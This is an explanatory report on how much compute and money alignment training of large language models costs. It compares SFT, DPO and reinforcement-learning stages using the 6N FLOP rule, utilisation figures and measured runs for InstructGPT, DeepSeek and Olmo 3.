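# The cost of alignment training in large language models, and whether making it cheaper is a safety concern

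## The stages of training and how their costs are counted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two phases. Pre-training, the longer and more expensive phase, runs trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) through the model until it predicts text well. Post-training is the series of shorter runs that follows, which turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Some of these runs make the model better at mathematics or programming. The rest shape how it behaves, and are called alignment training. Developers are more likely to do alignment training if it is cheap, but the behaviour it produces may then also be cheap to remove.

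Much of the discussion about the cost of alignment training goes back to a claim in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper in which OpenAI researchers described InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. The first lesson the paper lists for alignment research is that the cost of increasing a model's alignment is "modest relative to pretraining". That cost includes collecting the data and the compute for all training runs, including experimental ones, but the paper gives figures only for two finished runs. These took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work, explained below), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

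The claim may well be right, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it from those numbers. A proper check would require the company's payments to the roughly 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers, the compute used in failed and exploratory runs, and the researchers' time. It would also require the same items for GPT-3, because comparing one model's full cost with a single training run of the other would not give a meaningful ratio. Finally, people would have to agree on which training counts as alignment, which was fairly easy in 2022 but no longer is.

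### The stages in order

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good running example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of training (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

Pre-training turns raw text into a base model. Olmo's mix held about 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar sources. The model learns to predict the next token in each document, so nobody has to write example answers. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush and then runs on through governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar, much as a scraped web page might. A post-trained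 model of the same size answers in two sentences.

Many developers now add a mid-training stage, in which the model still predicts the next token but on selected data that is better and narrower. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says this stage usually targets mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long inputs. The field has no standard definition of mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with general data and is typically shorter than pre-training but longer than the fine-tuning that follows. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. Olmo was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, and trained on a further 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to handle long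 documents.

Mid-training produces a stronger base model. The Olmo team also used it to prepare the model for post-training, deliberately including instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning in the mix. The model therefore learns some instruction-following before post-training officially begins, and the cost of teaching it is counted as pre-training in any comparison.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on prompts paired with the answers the developer wants, so that it learns to answer questions rather than just continue the text. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the answers, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. Developers now also use other models to write answers. Olmo's SFT data, for example, includes synthetic answers with long reasoning.

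Preference training starts from the SFT model and uses judgements of which answer is better. Its original form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates several answers to each prompt and people rank them; the InstructGPT team did this for about 33,000 prompts. The developer then trains a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Next, the language model generates new answers, known as rollouts, to another batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels). The reward model scores each rollout, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler method that trains on stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop, according to an overview for engineers, *Large Language Models* (2026).

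SFT adjusts the model token by token towards one given text, while preference training compares whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid. Lambert describes the result of preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. He also reports that RLHF requires more compute, data and time than SFT.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the rollouts but replaces the human judge with a program. The developer supplies problems whose answers the program can check, such as sums or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts them, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which audits the energy use of Olmo 3, treats this as two computing jobs, a generator that writes the rollouts and a trainer that updates the model from them. The trained model solves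 more problems, often after reasoning at length.

### What counts as alignment training

Researchers use "alignment" for anything from one of these stages to all of post-training. In the narrow sense, it means preference training. Lambert reserves the phrase "align to human preferences" for RLHF and related methods, and describes SFT as teaching format and the basis of instruction-following. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) makes much the same distinction. The broad sense also includes SFT. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, groups supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under "alignment training", and OpenAI's 2022 comparison in effect did the same, since one of its two figures is for an SFT run. *ReMiT* (2026) uses the term even more broadly, describing the standard recipe as pre-training followed by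 "post-training for alignment", which seems to cover all training after the base model.

That loosest usage did little harm when post-training meant SFT and RLHF. It misleads now because post-training also includes RLVR, which mostly serves another purpose. In Lambert's account, RLVR improves performance in domains where a program can check the answer. It can also be done without the other stages. For one Olmo variant, RL-Zero, the team ran RLVR directly on the base model, with no SFT or preference training first. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo Think model, which reasons before answering, Morrison and colleagues count 661 GPU-hours of preference training and about 96,000 of RLVR, so that model's post-training total mostly measures practice at reasoning rather than alignment training.

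The same training method can serve more than one purpose. According to Morrison and colleagues, RLVR raised Olmo 3's scores on instruction-following tests by 8 to 13 points over DPO, but its scores on complex reasoning by only 5 to 6. The Olmo team also chose the preference data for the Think model partly to extend its reasoning, so even a DPO run can be ability training. Purpose is still a better basis than method for counting costs, so alignment training here means the part of post-training meant to shape behaviour, such as following instructions, being honest and refusing harmful requests.

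In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that regulators let developers leave out of the count any activity that only reduces risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, provided the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. They concede that it is hard to decide which activities qualify. The Olmo accounts sort costs by method, so a reader has to guess each stage's purpose from its name.

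### The units, and one run in all of them

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines it as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the computer's form of decimals). Training a large model takes so many FLOPs that researchers use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for one day, or about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) compares it to the kilowatt-hour. Both units measure the work done regardless of which machine did it.

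A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, whether or not the processor is busy. Developers can log GPU-hours easily, but the totals are comparable only for the same type of processor. For this reason, Morrison and colleagues count the 4.9 million hours the Olmo team used on AMD chips to generate training data separately from the hours on Nvidia H100s. Dollar figures are usually GPU-hours multiplied by a market rental price, so they may not match what anyone paid. Days elapsed measure calendar time, including crashes and waiting.

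The main pre-training run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 shows how the units relate. Each H100 processed 1,960 tokens a second at full speed, so the run's 5.5 trillion tokens needed about 2.8 billion GPU-seconds, or 780,000 GPU-hours. Ettinger and colleagues report that the chips ran at roughly 41 per cent of their theoretical peak, which Nvidia puts at just under 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for the 16-bit arithmetic involved. Each chip therefore performed about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, and the whole run used about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or about 13,000 petaflop/s-days. At $2 per H100-hour, the price the Olmo team assumed, the run would cost $1.56 million, and 1,024 GPUs would finish it in 32 days.

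In practice the run took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024, with crashes and restarts along the way.

| Unit | At full speed throughout | From the days elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | the same |
| Petaflop/s-days | about 13,000 | the same |
| GPU-hours (H100) | about 780,000 | about 977,000 |
| Dollars at $2 an hour | $1.56 million | $1.95 million |
| Days | 32, on 1,024 GPUs | 44.5, on 512 and then 1,024 |

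The useful arithmetic is identical in both columns and the bill differs by a quarter. Morrison and colleagues give a third figure for the same run, 1.05 million GPU-hours. (Their table labels it 6 trillion tokens, which is roughly the size of the data mix; the run stopped at 5.5 trillion.)

Converting machine time to FLOP is even less precise than the reverse when a developer doesn't disclose what share of peak speed its chips reached. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* usually assumed 33 per cent in such cases, and its estimates were meant to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three. Small differences between published FLOP totals therefore mean very little.

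Ettinger and colleagues reported how long training took because they thought a single dollar figure would be unrepresentative. They count about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s from the start of training to the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter Think model, or $2.75 million at their assumed price. Post-training took about nine of those days. An unstable cluster added waiting time, so a DPO sweep that needed about 18 hours of training took several days.

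### Three choices that change the total

Settle the unit and the meaning of alignment, and two careful people can still arrive at totals that differ many times over.

People may disagree about whether to count only the final run, which produced the released model. Most do so by convention, and *Compute and AI Alignment* notes that "compute used for training" usually refers to that run alone. The rest is development compute, which covers parameter searches, failed runs and trial mixes of data. Morrison and colleagues found that it made up 82 per cent of all GPU-hours for Olmo 3. The 56 days above exclude most of it, because the team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the larger one.

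The right figure depends on who is asking. A group that copies a published recipe pays about what the final run cost, while the group that developed the recipe also paid for the work of finding it. Casper and colleagues want regulators to count everything that went into the finished system, because developers could game a narrower count. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. The developer trained it partly on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million excludes the cost of R1.

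Counting only compute can distort the cost of alignment training. Casper and colleagues observe that data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while data written by machines is cheap but uses a great deal. If a developer replaced human rankings with a model's, a compute-only account would show alignment using more compute even if the total bill fell. For InstructGPT, such an account would probably understate the cost. Its compute was small, but the team collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons "for cost reasons", which suggests that labels were the tighter constraint. Staff costs are less visible. Lambert writes of technical teams of tens to hundreds of people, yet Casper and colleagues leave human labour out of their otherwise broad definition of development.

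The remaining choice is how to count the cost of a base that several models share. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 (Instruct gives short, direct answers) came from the same pre-training run. The cost of that run can be counted in full for each model, split between them, or left out as already spent. Papers also differ on what belongs to the shared base. Ettinger and colleagues class SFT on reasoning examples as post-training, but Morrison and colleagues include it in the base because both versions build on it. For the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, classing it as post-training raises post-training from 0.6 per cent of the base's GPU-hours to 2.3 per cent. Regulators face a similar difficulty, and Casper and colleagues suggest that they might regulate developers or whole model families instead of single models.

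Developers who download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and change, pay nothing for pre-training. The absolute cost of the later stages matters to them, not the cost relative to pre-training.

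## What drives the compute cost of each stage

The compute a training stage takes depends mainly on the number of parameters in the model, N, and the number of tokens the model processes. Parameters are the values that training adjusts. In a forward pass, the model reads a token and predicts the next one. To do this, it multiplies almost every parameter by some value and adds the product to a running total. These are two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, or about 2N FLOP per token.

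Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. For every layer, the computer calculates both how to change that layer's parameters and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token, bringing the total for training to about 6N. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the 6N rule for both pre-training and SFT. When a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.

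The rule leaves out attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Attention needs more compute as the text gets longer, but the omission is usually small. In an 8-billion-parameter model with a typical layout (32 layers, each 4,096 values wide), attention adds about 2 per cent to the compute needed for a 1,000-token answer and about 16 per cent to that for a 10,000-token one.

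Suppose a developer pre-trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, somewhat less than the main run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

SFT takes the same compute per token as pre-training, because only the text differs. Fine-tuning the example model on 2 billion tokens takes 9.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or about 0.013 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. The total depends on the number of tokens processed, which can be much larger than the number in the dataset. Three passes over the data take three times as much compute as one, and Shen and colleagues also count the padding that brings short examples up to a standard length.

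DPO runs each stored pair of answers through two copies of the model. One copy learns. The other, called the reference model, stays frozen as it was at the start. Both calculate how probable each answer is, and training minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y<sub>w</sub>)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>w</sub>) − log π(y<sub>l</sub>)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>l</sub>) ] )

y<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer and y<sub>l</sub> the rejected one, while π and π<sub>ref</sub> are the probabilities from the model being trained and its frozen copy. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model is kept close to the frozen copy. The formula rewards the model for favouring the preferred answer by a wider margin than it did at the start of training.

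Each token therefore takes 6N FLOP in the learning copy and 2N in the frozen one, or 8N in total. With 200,000 pairs of 1,000-token answers, the example model processes 400 million tokens, which takes 2.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, about 0.004 per cent of pre-training compute. A developer can save a little compute by calculating the reference probabilities once and storing them, since they never change. Further passes over the same pairs then take 6N per token.

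### Online reinforcement learning

In online training the model writes new answers as it learns, whereas offline methods such as DPO use stored ones. Suppose the developer has the model write eight answers to each of 200,000 prompts, again of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 1.6 billion rollout tokens. Writing each token takes 2N FLOPs. The reference model then uses another 2N to process it, so that the training algorithm can penalise answers that drift too far from the original model. A reward model of the same size uses 2N more, and the update takes the usual 6N.

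The total is 12N FLOP per token, or 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in all, about 0.02 per cent of pre-training compute. Training the reward model beforehand on 200,000 pairs would add 1.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. If the answers were ten times longer, the 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP would rise tenfold, to 0.2 per cent of pre-training compute, even with the same number of prompts and judgements. This matters because reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer.

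The usual algorithm for RLHF, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far any one update can move the model. Most versions also train a value model, which estimates at each token how well the answer will eventually score, so that PPO can reinforce answers that turn out better than expected. A value model as large as the language model takes 6N per token to train, plus 2N if a separate pass collects the estimates beforehand, which brings PPO's total to between 18N and 20N. Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares each answer's score with the average for other answers to the same prompt.

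Published formulas vary because each leaves out whatever its system doesn't use. Shen and colleagues train models to solve chess puzzles and need no reward model, because a program checks the moves. They count 10N, or 8N without a reference model. *sGPO* (2026) also gives about 10N and adds that overheads raise the effective compute. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) count 10N for a GRPO run that trains a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests. The count rises to 12N if the system recalculates the probabilities the model assigned to its answers when it wrote them. This 12N is made up differently from the 12N in the example above. Their total also excludes the compute used by the commercial model that served as the judge.

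All these formulas assume that the model learns from every answer it writes, which is often untrue. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same, so some systems discard such groups. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports the effect for an 8-billion-parameter model acting as an agent, which carries out tasks in several steps. Generation took 89 per cent of the FLOP and training 11 per cent. Given the FLOP per token for each, the model must have read or written about 24 tokens for every one it trained on.

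Reinforcement learning does not always need more compute than SFT. In a mathematics experiment, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts SFT at 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and the short reinforcement learning run after it at 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Reinforcement learning used more compute per token (8N FLOP, against 6N for SFT) but processed far fewer tokens.

### Why dollars and FLOP diverge

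Developers pay for GPU-hours, and a GPU performs much less arithmetic in an hour of generation than in an hour of training. During training the whole text already exists, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens at once, whereas during generation each token depends on the one before. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes how the model reads an entire prompt in one pass but needs a separate pass, in sequence, for every token it writes.

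On each of those passes, the chip must fetch the parameters from memory. The example model occupies 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so the fetch takes nearly 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.016 milliseconds. Generating one answer at a time would therefore use about 0.3 per cent of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Developers instead generate many answers together, so that one fetch serves them all. This helps a lot, but every unfinished answer takes up additional memory, and the batch shrinks as the shorter answers finish.

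In a simple system, the hardware that trains the model sits idle until the last long answer is complete, and the hardware that generates answers then sits idle during the update. Developers can reduce this idle time by running the two jobs at once, but the model then learns from answers written by a slightly older version of itself.

The share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic is called utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, use it to turn FLOP into money:

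cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and SFT. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 per cent in the main text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix on their simulation, and they don't explain the difference. Their ranges fall below the 41 per cent that the Olmo team reported, partly because they are for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

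The table applies these ranges to the example. DPO is treated like SFT because it involves no generation. For reinforcement learning, the table lists the main text's range first, then the appendix's.

| Stage | Tokens processed | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Share of pre-training FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15 trillion | 6N | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 100% | 580,000–1,350,000 |
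| SFT | 2 billion | 6N | 9.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.013% | 77–180 |
| DPO | 0.4 billion | 8N | 2.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.004% | 21–48 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000-token answers | 1.6 billion | 12N | 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.02% | 220–860, or 430–4,300 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000-token answers | 16 billion | 12N | 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.2% | 2,200–8,600, or 4,300–43,000 |

At $2 an hour, the DPO run costs less than $100. The long-answer reinforcement learning run could cost from about $4,300 to $86,000, mostly because utilisation is uncertain. Even the highest figure is modest compared with the cost of pre-training.

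Real runs can fall below the published ranges for hardware utilisation. The GRPO run by Latif and colleagues needed 4.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, which an H100 working at the Olmo team's rate would finish in about 18 minutes. The run occupied eight GPUs for 5.7 hours, or 45.7 GPU-hours. Each GPU therefore averaged 2.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, less than 1 per cent of the peak speed of an A100, the Nvidia generation before the H100. The set-up explains much of this, because seven GPUs generated only 64 answers between them at each step, one GPU did all the learning, and the system had to wait for an outside judge and then copy the new parameters back to the generating GPUs. A large developer would do better, but a small group doing its own safety training may well not.

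*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic estimate. It prices the training of a 4-billion-parameter model on rented A100s, assuming 40 per cent utilisation for training and 20 per cent for generation. Under these assumptions, reinforcement learning with eight 512-token answers per prompt costs about $0.0005 per prompt, and generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic and about 40 per cent of the cost.

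### What the cheaper methods cut, and what they give up

DPO saves money mainly by removing generation from the training run. It also needs less memory because it does without the reward and value models. Standard training stores about 16 bytes for every parameter it changes, which covers the parameter, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and the records that the optimiser keeps. For the example model that is 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 on a single H100. PPO trains two such models and holds two frozen ones at 16 gigabytes each, for a total of 288 gigabytes. DPO trains one and holds one frozen, for a total of 144 gigabytes.

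An early measurement suggested that offline training can take far less compute than PPO. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained 8-billion-parameter models at Nvidia on about 100,000 samples. PPO took 730 A100-hours, while their best offline method took 65, including data preparation. For that method, which was not DPO, the researchers put each answer's reward score into the prompt during training, then asked for a high score when they used the model. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the two about equally, at 7.06 for the offline method and 7.02 for PPO. Another method, which discarded low-scoring answers, took only 27.5 A100-hours but scored 6.05, below the 6.45 of plain SFT.

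The comparison reflects the software used at the time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their PPO system was not fully optimised and, in particular, did not overlap generation with training. By the formulas above, PPO should have needed only two or three times the arithmetic of the offline method for the same number of tokens, yet it used eleven times the GPU-hours. Most of the gap therefore probably came from idle or poorly used chips, which later software could fix. The evaluation measured helpfulness on 160 prompts and provides little evidence about safety.

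Offline training can also move the compute used to generate answers outside the training run. If a large model wrote the stored answers, generating them may have taken more compute than the training run itself. Generating data for Olmo 3, for example, took 4.9 million AMD GPU-hours. A developer who downloads a finished dataset avoids using that compute, but it is still part of the method's total.

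DPO's main disadvantage is that the model gets no feedback on what it currently writes. It trains on stored answers from other models or from an earlier version of itself, and during training it may develop faults that none of those answers contain. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters for safety by comparing ordinary DPO with an online version. In the online version, the model wrote eight new answers to each prompt in every pass over the data, and a separate reward model scored them. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers across three sets of harmful prompts and two automated judges.

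| Model | SFT | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.0% | 25.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 25.0% | 25.7% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.4% | 10.8% | 4.8% |

Online training did better than offline DPO in every comparison, and for Qwen it cut unsafe answers by more than half. The 13-billion-parameter Llama improved much less. The comparisons used small, older models and one training dataset, so the size of the effect for other models and data is uncertain.

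Deng and colleagues estimate that online training takes 688 times as much compute as SFT, which is far too high. They assume that the model reprocesses the whole text for each new token, whereas ordinary generation software stores the earlier results. With that correction, eight answers, eight scores and one update take about seven times as much compute as SFT, or a little under four times as much as offline DPO. Low utilisation would raise the ratio in GPU-hours, but probably not to hundreds. Their accounting is also uneven, because they count the sampling that their own method does before training as a single forward pass, and then claim that the method uses about 1/300 of the compute of online training.

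Developers can combine stored and new answers, and the order seems to matter. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave better results than a method that mixes one stored expert answer into each group of seven new ones. The short version of the sequence used 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, against 6.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> for the mixed method. These results support running a low-compute offline stage first when training for reasoning, but they don't settle whether the same holds for safety.

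Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the memory needed for training. The developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones, arranged as pairs of narrow matrices whose product adjusts each large matrix in the model. The example model then needs 16 gigabytes for its frozen parameters and a little more for the adapters, instead of 128 gigabytes, so it fits easily on one GPU.

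The saving in compute is much smaller. Running the model forward still takes 2N per token, and passing the error back through every layer takes another 2N. Only the calculation of changes to the original parameters drops out, so training takes about 4N per token instead of 6N, a saving of one third. With DPO the total falls from 8N to 6N, and with the 12N form of reinforcement learning it falls only to 10N, because generation and scoring are unchanged. LoRA also limits the kinds of change that training can make to each matrix. That may hardly matter for changing the model's tone or teaching it to refuse a familiar set of requests, but it could matter when the developer wants the model to learn something extensive.

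Some methods avoid the backward pass through the language model. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, freeze the model and train a small network on top of it to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. They report using as little as 17.6 per cent of DPO's compute. Much of that saving follows from the formulas, since a forward pass at 2N is a quarter of DPO's 8N. But the parameters that generate the text do not change, and Feng and Pilanci state that the method is not full training of the model in DPO's sense, so the 17.6 per cent figure compares the compute for two different kinds of training.

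Latif and colleagues use evolution strategies. They make 30 slightly altered copies of the model, score the answers each copy generates, and move the parameters towards the alterations that scored well. This takes only 2N FLOP per token and no more memory than running the model, but it needs many more answers. Their preferred version generated 90,000 answers against GRPO's 19,200, and used 3.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP against 4.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. It therefore used only about 16 per cent less compute overall, despite using a fifth as much per token.

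### How much a model learns for the compute

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gets between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pre-training. During most of pre-training, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write 10,000 tokens or more and then receive at most one bit. Ord guesses that an agent working on a long task might use a million tokens per attempt.

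The same calculation applies to alignment training. In the example, 1.6 million answers with a pass-or-fail score carry at most 1.6 million bits of information, or 0.001 per token. Making the answers ten times longer cuts that to 0.0001. DPO provides one bit for each pair of answers, or 0.0005 per token. SFT provides far more information per token because the model is given a correct next token at every step. Alignment training with short answers is therefore less wasteful than the reasoning runs that concern Ord, but the pattern is similar.

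Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less in either case. He also notes that developers can give partial credit, which conveys more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful to know, while the exact wording of a careless online comment usually isn't. This last point weakens his argument considerably when applied to alignment, where a developer may want only a modest change in behaviour that the base model can already produce. Ord attributes the success of reinforcement learning to its teaching narrow skills in depth, and says it does little for general ability.

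Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to a different essay by Ord and doesn't address his count of bits per token. In that essay, Ord used charts that OpenAI published for its o1 reasoning model to estimate that a developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting the model think 100 times longer. Epoch AI objects that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better algorithms can change the slope. In one study it cites, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that longer thinking is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve that way.

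Experiments that measure results directly give a less bleak picture. Shen and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning for their chess models. For the smallest model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. Haupt and colleagues estimated the cheapest way to improve a 4-billion-parameter model on each of several thousand benchmark questions. SFT was cheapest for about half, reinforcement learning for a third and more pre-training for 14 per cent. However, they priced SFT by the cost of generating its examples and fitted the pre-training trend to three versions of the model.

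Reinforcement learning can therefore be a good use of compute despite providing little information per token, at least once a model has had a good deal of pre-training. The chess results also somewhat support Ord's explanation. Reinforcement learning made the models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but it barely changed how often the larger models solved it at least once in sixteen attempts, and sometimes slightly reduced that rate.

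## Measured costs of the final training runs, 2022 to 2026

Few developers publish the cost of their final runs in enough detail to separate post-training from pre-training. OpenAI did so for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. DeepSeek did so in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), while *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives a ratio without the underlying hours. Morrison and colleagues measured each stage for Olmo 3. The last column of the table compares post-training with the main pre-training run alone.

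| Model | Pre-training run | Post-training | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B (2022) | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | SFT 4.9, RLHF 60 | 0.13% and 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,664,000 H800-hours | 5,000 | 0.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | the same run as V3 | 46,000, or 147,000 with R1-Zero | 1.7% or 5.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct (2025) | 1,050,287 H100-hours | 7,128 | 0.7% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | the same run as Instruct | 96,561 | 9.2% |
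| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | no figure | no figure | more than 10% |

The percentages are easier to compare than the hours because the runs used different chips, but OpenAI's are shares of FLOP and the others are shares of GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of GPU-hours than of FLOP, because a chip does less arithmetic per hour during generation.

### InstructGPT and DeepSeek-V3

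At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the compute used for InstructGPT's SFT run would have trained a 175-billion-parameter model on about 400 million tokens, or about 31,000 for each of the 13,000 prompts in the training set. The model must have seen the same examples many times, and the token count probably includes padding.

Some of the 60 petaflop/s-days used for RLHF went on protecting the model's existing abilities. When OpenAI trained with PPO alone, the model got worse at several standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI therefore mixed in more training on pre-training text, which recovered much of the loss.

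People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI concluded that more alignment training was better value than a larger model, at least for its customers' tasks.

Both runs count as alignment training, but the researchers did not train the model to refuse harmful requests in either. They let it comply, and described this as perhaps its greatest limitation. When they told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The 1.8 per cent therefore covers training the model to follow instructions and be truthful more often, but not to refuse, which would have needed more data and training.

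DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion for each token. Pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took just under two months on 2,048 GPUs. Post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, which would have taken about two and a half hours on the same cluster. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, post-training cost $10,000 out of a total of $5.576 million.

Post-training's share was about a tenth of what it had been for InstructGPT nearly three years earlier, mainly because pre-training had grown while post-training compute had hardly changed. By the 6N rule, V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly ten times GPT-3's. If V3's chips had run as fast in post-training as in pre-training, its 5,000 hours of post-training would have taken about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, compared with 5.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> for InstructGPT's two runs. The chips probably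 ran more slowly than that, so the post-training total was probably a little lower.

Besides the cost of the R1-series model that helped to train V3, the 5,000 hours exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The 32-billion-parameter Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 share the first four rows of this table and differ in the rest. Morrison and colleagues measured the GPUs' power draw and roughly doubled the figure to account for the rest of the data centre.

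| Version | Stage | GPU-hours | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Pre-training | 1,050,287 | 1,422,705 |
| Both | Mid-training, two runs | 29,058 | 40,543 |
| Both | Training on long documents | 23,497 | 26,559 |
| Both | SFT on reasoning examples, two runs | 18,070 | 24,864 |
| Instruct | SFT | 647 | 875 |
| Instruct | DPO | 775 | 441 |
| Instruct | RLVR | 5,706 | 4,343 |
| Think | DPO | 661 | 499 |
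| Think | RLVR | 95,900 | 97,965 |

After the split, Think took about 13.5 times as many GPU-hours as Instruct and 17 times as much energy. The energy gap is wider because generating rollouts, which draws more power than training on them, took 71 per cent of Think's post-training hours but only 40 per cent of Instruct's. A GPU draws about 600 watts while generating rollouts but only 130 to 220 watts when used for training, because it spends about three-quarters of that time waiting for rollouts to arrive. Generation accounted for 87 per cent of the energy used in Think's post-training.

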